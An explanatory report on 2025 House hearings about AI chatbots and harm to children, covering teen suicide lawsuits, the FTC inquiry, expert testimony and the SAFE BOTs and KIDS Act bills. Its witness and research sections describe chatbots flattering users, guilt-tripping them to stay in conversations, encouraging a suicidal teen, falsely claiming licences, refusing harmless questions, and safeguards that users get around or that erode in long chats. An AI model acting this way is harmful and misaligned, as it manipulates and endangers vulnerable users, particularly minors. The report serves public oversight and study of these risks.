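# House Energy and Commerce hearings on AI chatbots and risks to children

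## The deaths, lawsuits and federal inquiry behind the hearings

Between September and December 2025, the US House Energy and Commerce Committee held three hearings wholly or partly about AI chatbots and the harm they may do to children. Its Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations held the main hearing on 18 November. By then, several families had sued chatbot companies over the suicides of their teenage children. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had also ordered seven companies to explain how they protect young users.

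### The committee and its powers

Energy and Commerce writes much of the federal law on consumer protection and public health, and it oversees the agencies that enforce it. The two agencies that matter most for chatbots are the FTC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FTC enforces the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which restricts the collection of data from children under 13, and can act against companies that mislead customers about a product's safety. The FDA decides whether a company may market software as a treatment for an illness. A House bill giving either agency new duties over chatbots would normally start in this committee.

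Republicans held the House majority in 2025, so a Republican, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, chaired the committee. Frank Pallone of New Jersey was the ranking member, or senior Democrat.

At a hearing, members question witnesses on the public record. The committee usually invites its witnesses, but it can also subpoena testimony and documents. A hearing cannot change the law. That requires a bill, a markup (the session at which members amend the bill and vote on sending it forward), votes in both chambers and, ordinarily, the president's signature. Members also cannot fine a company or rule that its product caused a death. Regulators and courts have those powers, and by November 2025 both were considering matters involving chatbots.

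### Three kinds of chatbot

A general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is built for many tasks. A companion chatbot is one that a company markets, or that people use, as a friend, romantic partner or fictional character. The best-known examples are on Character.AI, where users talk to characters that they or other users have invented. A therapy chatbot is built specifically to provide mental health support, and licensed therapists may have helped design it.

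Republican committee staff made nearly the same distinctions in their briefing memo for the main hearing, *Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations Hearing on November 18, 2025* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2025), but used "entertainment" chatbots for what others call companions. They wrote that neither general-purpose nor entertainment chatbots could respond effectively to a mental health crisis, and that the FDA had not approved any chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder.

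The categories overlap because many people use general-purpose chatbots for therapy and company. A teenager can treat ChatGPT as a confidant without opening a companion app, and a law that covered only products sold as companions would not protect that teenager. Nobody knew how common this was, and the staff warned that data on how many users were under 18 and how many hours they spent on chatbots were scarce. The staff cited Pew Research Center surveys in which about one in ten parents of a child aged 5 to 12 said the child used chatbots, and 26 percent of teenagers said they had used ChatGPT for schoolwork.

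### The teenagers' cases

Congress took up the subject mainly because of the deaths of three teenagers. Most public information about the deaths comes from the families' legal complaints, which give only one side's account. No court has found that a chatbot caused any of the deaths.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in early 2024 after developing a deep relationship with characters on Character.AI. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which now employs both men. Duffy summarises her main claims for CNN in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Garcia alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards to prevent the relationship, that the relationship led her son to withdraw from his family, and that the platform did not respond adequately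 when he began to write about harming himself. According to the court documents, in the moments before he died he was exchanging messages with a bot that urged him to "come home" to it. Garcia also claimed that the chatbot was hyper-sexualised and that its makers had designed it to appeal to children.

Two more families had sued Character.AI by September 2025. One family said their 13-year-old daughter took her own life after telling chatbots about her mental health struggles and having sexually explicit conversations with them. The other lawsuit concerned a 14-year-old girl who attempted suicide after her mother cut off her access to the app.

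A filing in Garcia's case on 7 January 2026 showed that she had reached a settlement with all the defendants, who also settled four other suits in New York, Colorado and Texas. CNN listed those four by state, not by child, so its report does not show whether the 13-year-old's family was among them. The court documents did not disclose the terms, and judges still had to approve the settlements, the Associated Press (2026) reported. A settlement ends a suit without a finding of fault, so Garcia's claim that the company was responsible for her son's death never reached a jury.

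Nine months later, on 12 October 2026, Character Technologies, the firm behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware. The company told the court that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," had helped to drain its cash (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). A Chapter 11 filing generally halts private lawsuits against the company that files and makes anyone it owes money, including under a settlement, a creditor in the bankruptcy. It does not ordinarily halt lawsuits against co-defendants such as Google, or actions by state governments enforcing their own consumer protection laws. It is unclear how much the families who settled could lose, because the public does not know the settlement amounts or whether the company had already paid them.

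CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that Character.AI listed assets of between $50 million and $100 million, and that Disney agreed to pay $20 million for some of its intellectual property. CNN also reported that, when it filed, the company planned to seek a court-supervised sale by the end of the year and said it would wind the platform down if no sale went through. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of state attorneys general filed a notice on 14 October telling the court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy, and reserving the states' right to object later.

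Adam Raine's case differs in that it concerns a general-purpose chatbot and is ongoing. Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, had been using ChatGPT before he died by suicide, and his parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) reported their claims that their son came to depend on the product psychologically and that it encouraged and guided his suicide.

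At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raines' suit with about a dozen others, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In California, coordination means that one judge manages the evidence and legal questions the cases share. Most of the early suits concerned adults. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, counted only two minors in the eight cases described in the original motion, Raine and a 17-year-old.

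The group has grown quickly, reaching 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Makers of products face strict liability for defects, so a plaintiff need not prove carelessness. OpenAI argues that this rule doesn't apply because it provides a service. The families answer that choices such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety are design defects. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported in July that the litigation could last for years. News searches in early December turned up no trial date for the Raines.

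State governments have since sued as well. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies two main allegations in the eight complaints: that OpenAI promised parents and the public a level of safety its products lacked, and that it collected children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks. A state can win on the first allegation by showing that OpenAI misled consumers, which is easier to prove than that a chatbot caused a particular death.

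### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC issued its orders on 11 September 2025 under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency require companies to supply information for a study without a specific law enforcement purpose. The companies have to answer, but the orders are not accusations of lawbreaking, and the study cannot itself end in a fine.

Seven companies received orders:

- Alphabet, the parent of Google
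- Character Technologies
- Instagram
- Meta Platforms, which owns Instagram
- OpenAI
- Snap, the maker of Snapchat and its My AI chatbot
- X.AI, the maker of Grok

Most of these firms do not specialize in companion chatbots. The FTC asked about chatbots "when acting as companions", which includes a general-purpose chatbot when a child uses it as a friend.

The agency asked how each firm makes money from users' engagement, how it develops and approves characters, and how it tests for harm before and after release. It also asked what the firms tell users and parents about risks, how they enforce their own age limits, and what they do with personal information from conversations. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025) adds that the FTC wanted to learn which age groups use companion chatbots, how long each group spends on them, which characters each prefers, and how often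 chatbots have sexually themed exchanges with minors. Only the companies hold those records, so complete answers would fill much of the gap in the data that committee staff complained about two months later.

The vote was 3–0, with no Democrats taking part because President Trump had removed the two Democratic commissioners earlier in the year. Guthrie, a Republican, and Pallone, a Democrat, welcomed the inquiry in a joint statement the same day (House Energy and Commerce Democrats, *Chairman Guthrie and Ranking Member Pallone Applaud FTC Decision*, 2025). They said they were "alarmed by recent incidents" involving minors, strongly supported the inquiry, and hoped Congress would build on it with "durable, bipartisan legislation".

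Searches in December 2026, fifteen months after the FTC began the study, found no report from it and no resulting enforcement action. That is slow but not unusual. The FTC announced no timetable, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) had warned clients that the agency often takes years to collect the answers, write a report and approve its release.

The subpoenas that the FTC sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 appear to belong to an investigation it opened that summer, separate from its 6(b) inquiry. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, connect the subpoenas with recent safety incidents at the two companies, and Anthropic never received a 6(b) order.

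### The three hearings

- **3 September 2025, Subcommittee on Health.** The subject was AI in health care generally, but the danger of chatbots to young people became a key topic. The witnesses included Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association, Michelle Mello of Stanford University, and executives from the health companies General Medicine, Viz.ai and Clover Health.
- **18 November 2025, Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations.** "Innovation with Integrity: Examining the Risks and Benefits of ..." The witnesses were Marlynn Wei, a psychiatrist and psychotherapist; John Torous, a psychiatrist who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston; and Jennifer King, a privacy and data policy fellow at Stanford.
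- **2 December 2025, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade.** This was a legislative hearing, at which members took up bills to protect children and teenagers online.

In September members of both parties had cited press reports of young people who confided in chatbots and came to harm. Fierce Healthcare's *Lawmakers air concerns about risks of AI chatbots for mental health support* notes in the rest of its title that none of them offered a concrete plan for overseeing AI. The November hearing had a narrower purpose. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie and Joyce Announce Oversight and Investigations Hearing* (2025), Guthrie and the subcommittee's chairman, John Joyce of Pennsylvania, said it would examine the risks, existing safeguards and how to keep users safe, "especially children and teens".

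The witnesses could serve that purpose only in part. Two psychiatrists and a privacy researcher could discuss the research, but no company sent anyone to answer for its safeguards, and no bereaved parent appeared. Parents had already testified on 16 September 2025 at *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism led by Senator Josh Hawley. House members therefore heard about the deaths secondhand, and they relied on their own staff's summary of company announcements for the companies' side.

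### What the companies had promised by November

Character.AI had gone furthest. In December 2024, after the first lawsuits, it added a crisis protocol, a set of programmed responses for when a user shows signs of suicide risk or another emergency. Users who mentioned suicide or self-harm would see a pop-up directing them to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. The company also began notifying users after an hour on the platform and reminding them that the characters are not real people. In October 2025, it announced a ban on users under 18, to take effect on 25 November, a week after the hearing. Until then, it would limit minors to two hours a day.

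The ban covered back-and-forth conversations with the bots, but Character.AI still let under-18s create one-time stories and videos, CNN reported in October 2026. The ban relies on age assurance, which means any method of establishing or estimating a user's age, from asking for a birthday to scanning a face. Character.AI said it would require verification from users it suspected of being under age, so a minor who raised no suspicion could presumably keep chatting.

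OpenAI chose to keep teenagers on ChatGPT and give their parents some control. Parents could link accounts, set quiet hours and switch off features such as voice mode and image generation. They could not read the conversations, but OpenAI would notify them if its system detected signs of a serious safety risk, including self-harm. In October 2025 OpenAI also released a model developed with advice from mental health experts to respond better to people in crisis. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would relax restrictions for adults and allow erotica behind an age gate.

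Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Meta said it was revising the rules. In October it promised new controls for early 2026. Parents could choose which characters their child talked to and would receive summaries of the chats. The bots would steer teenagers away from romance, self-harm and eating disorders.

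The other companies took smaller measures. Google applied stricter content rules to teenagers on Gemini and showed them a video about responsible use. X.AI had a Kids Mode for Grok that parents could lock with a PIN. Snap let parents block My AI, but only if the child had accepted an invitation to its Family Center, and the child could leave at any time.

House Energy and Commerce Committee staff told members it was "not clear" whether the companies' steps would adequately protect users, especially children. Their doubt was reasonable, since nearly everything on the list came from the companies' own announcements, and parental controls do nothing for a child whose parents never set them up. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege that some of its guardrails are easy to get around and that the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app are part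 of a façade of safety.

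## What the witnesses said about harm to children

All three witnesses on 18 November thought chatbots could harm children and wanted companies to share data that would show how often this happens. Marlynn Wei supplied most of the statistics. John Torous warned that safeguards can fail and that the research is weak, and Jennifer King described the commercial reasons for keeping users talking. Hardly any of their evidence came from real conversations between children and chatbots.

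### Marlynn Wei: the danger of companion chatbots

Wei practises in New York and treats adults. According to Rev's *Chatbot Congressional Hearing*, a rough transcript, she set out four areas of risk in her opening statement:

- Users may grow dependent on a chatbot, become lonelier or withdraw from other people.
- A chatbot may invent facts or reinforce a delusion, because it cannot check what is real.
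- It may miss the signs of a mental health crisis or respond badly to them.
- Conversations lack the legal protection of a talk with a doctor, models can reproduce biases in their training data, and users can find ways around the safeguards.

Wei, in *Testimony of Marlynn Wei*, her written statement, covered the same ground under three headings and listed the studies behind her claims.

She told members that companion chatbots were "the riskiest, we think, based on what we see". She said they were more prone to sycophancy, meaning flattering users and agreeing with them, and sometimes put emotional pressure on people who tried to leave. She was most worried about children of 13 and 14 because they tend to trust AI more than older teenagers do. She cited a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, in which 72 percent of teenagers had tried an AI companion. A third of those who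 used one said they had discussed something important with it instead of with a person.

Wei also described benefits. General-purpose chatbots can explain a disorder, suggest ways of coping and point people towards treatment. Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness at first, though the effect often fades. In one study, 3 percent of students said a companion chatbot had helped stop their suicidal thoughts.

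Her estimate that 25 to 50 percent of people use chatbots for mental health support is probably too high for teenagers. The Pew Research Center found that 12 percent of US teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or guidance, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*.

### John Torous: safeguards that fade

Joyce, the subcommittee's chairman, asked Torous to imagine a depressed teenager who trusts a chatbot and asks it how to end his life. He asked how safeguards could put that teenager's safety first.

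Torous said nobody could guarantee that a chatbot would reply safely. A chatbot generates replies by probability instead of following a fixed decision tree, so the same message can produce a safe answer one time and an unsafe one the next. His research team therefore gives a chatbot the same test case many times, sometimes millions, to learn the range of its responses.

He also said that safeguards weaken in long conversations. Companies had added filters for dangerous words and phrases, but in reports of people who came to harm after days, weeks or months of using a chatbot, the chatbot seemed to get confused and the guardrails disappeared. If he is right, protection is weakest for the users most likely to have grown attached. His evidence was incident reports, which can show that safeguards sometimes fail this way but not how often.

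Torous thought the companies wanted safer products but had little financial reason to pay for the work. In *Written Statement of John Torous* (2025), he asked Congress to support research through the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and to create secure ways for companies to share data with scientists and regulators. At the hearing he also called for public benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone could run on a chatbot. He said Congress could tell the NIH or the FDA to develop them, and that companies would then have to compete on safety. His own group is building benchmarks with the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a patient advocacy organisation.

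He told members that most chatbots had learned about mental health from Reddit, the discussion site. In writing, he said only that Reddit was the most common source of training data for the mental health tools whose research his team had reviewed.

### Jennifer King: the business of keeping users talking

King (2025), in *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users*, traced the flattery to a business model that chatbot companies inherited from social media. The longer people talk, the more data a company collects and the more chances it has to make money from them. As an example, she told members that many users complained when OpenAI tried to make ChatGPT less sycophantic in the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

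King wrote that chatbots are excessively agreeable "by design". That may overstate how deliberate this is. Companies train models partly on the responses users prefer, and people like to hear that they are right, so a model can become sycophantic without anyone intending it.

She was also concerned about what developers do with conversations afterwards. She and her colleagues had studied the privacy policies of six US developers and found that all six used people's chats to train models by default. At least two seemed to offer no way to opt out, and half appeared to keep chats indefinitely. Some developers barred under-18s and others said they did not train on minors' data, but some did not explain how they treated users aged 13 and over.

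A model can memorise pieces of its training data and repeat them word for word, so a chatbot trained on users' chats could plausibly repeat a child's confession to a stranger. Researchers have shown models repeating text from the internet this way, but King acknowledged that they had not yet shown it with users' chats.

### The psychologists' testimony in September

Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association had raised some of the same worries before the Health Subcommittee on 3 September. Route Fifty's *Psychology experts call for AI age controls and chatbot tailoring* (2025) reports that her top two requests were chatbots tailored to each user and guardrails that vary by age. She also said her association saw "immense potential" for AI in health care.

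Her request for age-specific guardrails fits Wei's point about younger teenagers. Tailoring could stop a chatbot from giving a 13-year-old advice meant for an adult, but Wei listed personalisation among the methods companion chatbots use to create "artificial intimacy".

### How well companion chatbots handle an emergency

Wei told the hearing that companion chatbots responded appropriately to teenagers' mental health emergencies 22 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for general-purpose chatbots. The figures come from *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025).

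The study covered 25 of the most visited chatbots, 15 companion and 10 general-purpose. One researcher posed as an adolescent and held three conversations with each, about suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

| Conversations in which the chatbot | Companion (45) | General-purpose (30) |
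|---|---|---|
| gave a fully appropriate response | 10 (22%) | 25 (83%) |
| recognised the need for further care | 18 (40%) | 27 (90%) |
| referred the user to a specific resource | 5 (11%) | 22 (73%) |

The gap is too large to dismiss as chance, but the percentages are less precise than they appear. Each chatbot was tested only once on each scenario, and Torous had explained why one run is weak evidence about a particular product. Only the top score on a three-point scale counted as appropriate, so the other 78 percent of companion responses were not all dangerous. Wei's phrase "mental health emergencies" was also imprecise, since a third of the conversations were about sexual assault and another third about substance use. The wording probably made little difference, because ratings were similar across the three scenarios.

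Nine of the 15 companion chatbots officially required users to be 18, but only five had any procedure for checking age, and asking for a date of birth counted as one. Brewster and colleagues analysed their data between March and July 2025, before OpenAI introduced parental controls and Character.AI stopped minors from holding open-ended chats.

### Whether chatbots manipulate users who try to leave

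Wei told members that five out of six AI companions use guilt or emotional pressure when people try to end a conversation. Members could easily take this to mean that those companions nearly always do it.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular companion apps 200 times each. In this stage, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user instead of a person. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and said goodbye. Two of the researchers then judged whether the reply was manipulative. Manipulative replies included "You're leaving already?" and "I exist solely for you".

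The rates were 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.AI and 13.5 percent for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It is a wellness app that the researchers included as a contrast because they expected it to behave well. The five ordinary companion apps all used these tactics, in an average of 37 percent of farewells.

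Representative Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, called the tactics a "coercive business practice". The test cannot establish that they were a business practice, because it recorded only what the chatbots wrote, not whether anyone at the companies intended it.

A further experiment showed that the tactics work, at least on adults. De Freitas and his co-authors had 1,161 people, with an average age of 42, talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants sent an average of 0.2 more messages after a polite farewell, and 3.6 more when the chatbot replied that it had one more thing to say. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, but enjoyment did not. Nobody has shown that teenagers react the same way, although they are unlikely to be much better at resisting.

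### What "50% more" means

Wei said that chatbots endorse users "50% more than humans would on ill-advised behaviors". Her source was *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). She kept close to the paper's abstract, but its detailed results are different.

Cheng and her co-authors gave 11 models three sets of messages, the first made up of ordinary requests for advice. Human advisers, mostly Reddit users and newspaper columnists, endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39 percent of these cases. The models' average was 47 percentage points higher, at about 86 percent. That is more than double the human rate, so "50% more" understates the gap.

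The other two sets contained the ill-advised behaviour. One consisted of Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of these posts. The human rate was zero, but only because the researchers had selected posts with that verdict. The last set described harmful or dishonest acts. Models endorsed 47 percent of them, and the researchers had no human answers for comparison. The study supports Wei's broader point that chatbots often approve of bad conduct, but it doesn't contain the comparison she described.

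Later in the hearing, Torous advised members to be careful with any study in which one language model grades another. Cheng's team had used a model to classify the responses, though they checked its classifications against people's.

The same researchers also tested how flattery affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version were 25 percent more convinced that they were right and 10 percent less willing to make amends than those who got a franker one. They also trusted the chatbot more. The final version of the paper, published in *Science* in March 2026, added another experiment with similar results. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an average participant age of 38, so teenagers' reactions can only be inferred.

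### Is the research on therapy chatbots promising?

Wei called the research on one therapy chatbot "promising". Torous said no well-designed, peer-reviewed and replicated research showed that any chatbot making mental health claims meaningfully improved clinical outcomes.

They discussed much the same evidence, particularly a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College had trained on material written by experts. According to CTBH, a Dartmouth research centre, the researchers recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some received Therabot, with daily prompts to use it for four weeks, while the rest went on a waiting list.

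People with depression who used Therabot reported an average 51 percent fall in symptoms, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). That figure doesn't subtract any improvement among people on the waiting list. Some people recover without treatment, so the fall can't all be attributed to Therabot.

Torous also objected to the waiting list. Unlike people on a waiting list, people who receive a new treatment get attention and expect to improve. "Everything beats a waitlist control," he wrote. He wanted trials with a digital control group, in which some participants might talk to ChatGPT about the weather while others received therapy from a chatbot. He also wanted other researchers to reproduce the results.

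Wei did not dispute this. She mentioned the waiting list herself and asked for larger, longer studies. She also cited an analysis of 18 trials in which chatbots reduced depression and anxiety after eight weeks but showed no significant benefit at three months. It is fair to call one good early result "promising" and still say that no product has passed Torous's stricter test.

His answer leaves out some earlier evidence. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, reports consistent short-term reductions in depression symptoms and mixed results for anxiety. But those studies covered different products, and success with one is weak evidence that another works and no evidence that companion chatbots do. Michael Heinz, who led the Therabot trial, wrote that companion chatbots "are not trained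 or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms" (quoted in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025)).

Researchers have since run a pilot trial closer to the kind Torous wanted. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 people to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. Again, all the participants were adults.

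### What the witnesses did not know

Representative Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, asked Wei about the long-term psychological effects of chatbots on adolescents. "Unfortunately, we don't know," Wei replied. Torous's team had reviewed studies of heavy screen use and found changes in children's attention, memory and social relationships. He expected chatbots to have similar effects but said that nobody had yet established that they do.

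The witnesses also could not say how often users have a crisis while talking to a chatbot. The best figure came from OpenAI, which said that more than a million people a week have ChatGPT conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Torous gave no breakdown by age, and the figure does not measure whether ChatGPT helped those people or made them worse. Wei said that researchers were "flying blind" and asked Congress to make companies disclose how many crises they detect and how they respond.

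Wei said that "AI psychosis" is a name for press reports of people who lose touch with reality while using a chatbot, not a diagnosis. She did not know whether chatbots cause the illness or worsen it in people already at risk. King went further in her written statement, saying that news reports had documented that long sessions "can induce psychosis". Wei's position is safer because a report about one person cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot.

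### What researchers have learned since

The most useful newer source is *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, August 2026), which reviews tests of how general-purpose and companion chatbots respond to suicidal users. The reviewers work for Crisis Text Line, a text-message support service, so they have a professional interest in how chatbots compare with human services.

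They found that newer models respond much better than older ones when a simulated teenager states plainly that he or she wants to die. The newer models still do poorly when the teenager hints at it, speaks ambiguously or reveals warning signs over several messages, which is how adolescents often talk. In one study, researchers posed as a girl who wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity", and 30 percent of the chatbots supported the idea.

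The review also strengthens two of the warnings from November. One study of longer exchanges found that unsafe content increased as the conversation went on, as Torous had said. In tests by Common Sense Media, companion chatbots had trouble responding safely even to explicit statements of risk, which supports Wei's view that they are the more dangerous kind.

Other findings point to problems with the remedies. Chatbots can be too cautious as well as too permissive, and some refuse to answer harmless questions about suicide. Referring users to a helpline may help less than lawmakers hope. In a study of adults who had turned to chatbots during a crisis, none reported calling a crisis line that the chatbot had suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing. Torous's benchmarks also face difficulties. The latest models get nearly perfect scores on existing tests but still miss indirect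 signs of danger, and Zuromski and colleagues found no benchmark designed specifically for young people.

Zuromski and her co-authors found no study of real conversations between young people and chatbots, and none that followed young users over time to see whether chatbots raised or lowered their risk of suicide. This is the largest gap in the research, and the witnesses described it too.

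## The Republican case: disclosure, safety policies and information for parents

Republican leaders wanted to legislate without waiting for better research. They proposed a few fixed rules for chatbots that minors use, advice for families and a federal study of the effects. Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana sponsored the two main bills, the AWARE Act and the SAFE BOTs Act. In June 2026, the House passed versions of both as part of the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act.

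### Safety, innovation and the First Amendment

At the November hearing, Joyce said Congress had to balance the benefits of AI against the need to protect vulnerable people. Guthrie wanted the United States to win "the global race to AI dominance" and thought safer products would help. He also said chatbots could make it easier for people to take a first step towards mental health care. According to Rev's transcript, Houchin compared the rules she wanted to car seats and playground safety. She argued that innovation would succeed only if families trusted the tools their children used.

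Republicans also wanted a law that would survive in court. "A law that gets struck down in court does not protect a child," said Gus Bilirakis of Florida, who chaired the hearing on 2 December. Courts had blocked several state laws on children's online safety because they violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, explained to members that courts treat a law as a restriction on content if it makes companies judge which speech might harm a child (Hendrix, 2025, *Transcript*). Courts then apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. He said a federal appeals court had warned in 2024 that even a duty to assess the risk of harm could turn a rule about design into an unconstitutional rule about speech. Lekas represented companies that benefit from narrow laws, but the risk he described was real.

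Houchin's bill would mostly require companies to state particular facts at particular moments. This is easier to defend in court than a general order to prevent harmful conversations, which helps explain why the bill is so specific. But many harmful conversations would not violate its rules.

Some Democrats supported this approach. Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts worked with Houchin to introduce the AWARE Act and start a bipartisan caucus on children's online safety. Darren Soto of Florida spoke in favour of the SAFE BOTs Act on 2 December, citing Sewell Setzer's death.

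### The AWARE Act: advice for families

The AWARE Act would require the FTC to publish advice on chatbots for parents, teachers and minors within a year, but it would impose no new duties on companies. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026) requires the advice to cover the risks and benefits of chatbots, how they handle personal data, and how parents can help children use them safely.

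Torous had suggested something similar in November. He said few neutral, trustworthy sources taught young people about chatbots, and that Congress could support such sources without agreeing on new rules.

Wei thought parents would want more than general advice. She suggested independent ratings so that parents could look up the mental health risks of the chatbot their child was using. The AWARE Act doesn't require ratings, and the FTC would struggle to produce good ones without the companies' data on crises and harm.

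### What the SAFE BOTs Act would require

Houchin introduced the *SAFE BOTs Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) on 5 December, three days after the subcommittee discussed it. The bill applies to AI systems that companies market to consumers and that hold conversations in ordinary language, so it covers general-purpose, companion and therapy chatbots. It exempts websites and apps where chat is incidental to the main purpose, such as a shop's website with a customer service bot. Snap might also try to claim the exemption for its chatbot, My AI, because people use Snapchat mainly to message their friends.

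The bill protects users under 17, so it would not have covered the 17-year-old in the original group of California cases against OpenAI. A company owes its duties only to users it knows are minors, or would know are minors if it had not wilfully ignored the evidence. Suppose a 15-year-old enters a false date of birth but often asks for help with ninth-grade homework. The company could say it never noticed, and a regulator would have to show that the company had deliberately ignored the signs. The bill does not require companies to collect additional information about age.

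Houchin's bill would require a company to tell minors that its chatbot is an AI system and not a person, both at the start of their first interaction and whenever they ask. Houchin had said in November that users should know this "at all times", but a teenager who talked to the same character every day for a year might see the notice only once.

When a minor "prompts the chatbot about suicide or suicidal ideation", the company must show the minor how to contact a crisis hotline. It doesn't have to alert a parent, bring in a human or stop the chatbot from discussing methods of suicide.

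A company could not offer minors a chatbot that falsely states it is a licensed professional. Torous told members about a chatbot that had given out the licence number of a real therapist, who was surprised when a reporter called about it.

Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, wanted a broader ban. In November he said he was working on a bill to stop developers from "falsely indicating or implying" that a chatbot had a medical, legal or financial licence. In December he argued that the ban in the SAFE BOTs Act should protect adults too. A ban covering all ages would also be easier to apply, because a company would not need to know anyone's age. Houchin's wording would allow a character called "Therapist" to offer counselling as long as it never claimed to be licensed. A ban on implying a licence would close that gap.

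The bill would require companies to have reasonable policies to ensure that a chatbot suggests a break after three hours of continuous use. Character.AI was already notifying users after one hour. A teenager who chatted for two hours, stopped for dinner and chatted for two more might never see the suggestion. The bill also would not ban the guilt-inducing replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and his co-authors found.

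The bill would also require companies to have reasonable policies to "address" sexual material, gambling, illegal drugs, tobacco and alcohol. Its definition of sexual material covers pictures, video and other visual depictions, but not written conversations. Yet complaints about both Character.AI and Meta included sexual or romantic conversations with minors. The policies would not have to address self-harm or eating disorders either.

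The FTC could seek penalties for violations of the bill. State attorneys general could sue for damages or a court order, but not while the federal government was suing the same company over the same violation. The bill would give families no new right to sue.

The bill would have the National Institutes of Health (NIH) follow minors for four years to study how chatbots affect loneliness, anxiety, depression, social skills and suicidal thoughts. This is the bill's best answer to the witnesses, who had said that nobody knew the long-term effects. But the NIH's report is due within four years of the bill becoming law, which leaves no time to set up a four-year study or analyse its results. The bill also provides no money for the study and doesn't require companies to share data with the researchers.

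### What changed in the KIDS Act

Title IV of the KIDS Act keeps Houchin's rules on disclosure, hotlines, licences and breaks almost word for word. The study moves to another part of the package. The main differences are these:

| | SAFE BOTs Act, December 2025 | KIDS Act, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When a company has duties to a minor | It knows the user is a minor, or wilfully ignores the evidence | It knows or should have known |
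| Sexual content that policies must address | Visual material harmful to minors | Sexual exploitation and abuse, as defined in federal criminal law |
| Gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol | The subjects in general | Promotion of those that the law restricts for minors |
| Where states can sue | State or federal court | Federal court |
| State laws on the same matters | Not allowed | Allowed if they protect minors more |

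The new test of what a company knows is probably the most important change for chatbots. In the homework example, a regulator could argue that any reasonable company would have realised the user was a minor. It would no longer have to prove that the company had deliberately avoided finding out.

It is unclear how far that argument would go, because the KIDS Act also says companies need not collect new information about age. A company might have to act on clues already in its chat records, or it might claim that looking for them counts as collecting new information. In *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, Bernard (2026) questions how well this and other limits will fit with the package's main requirements.

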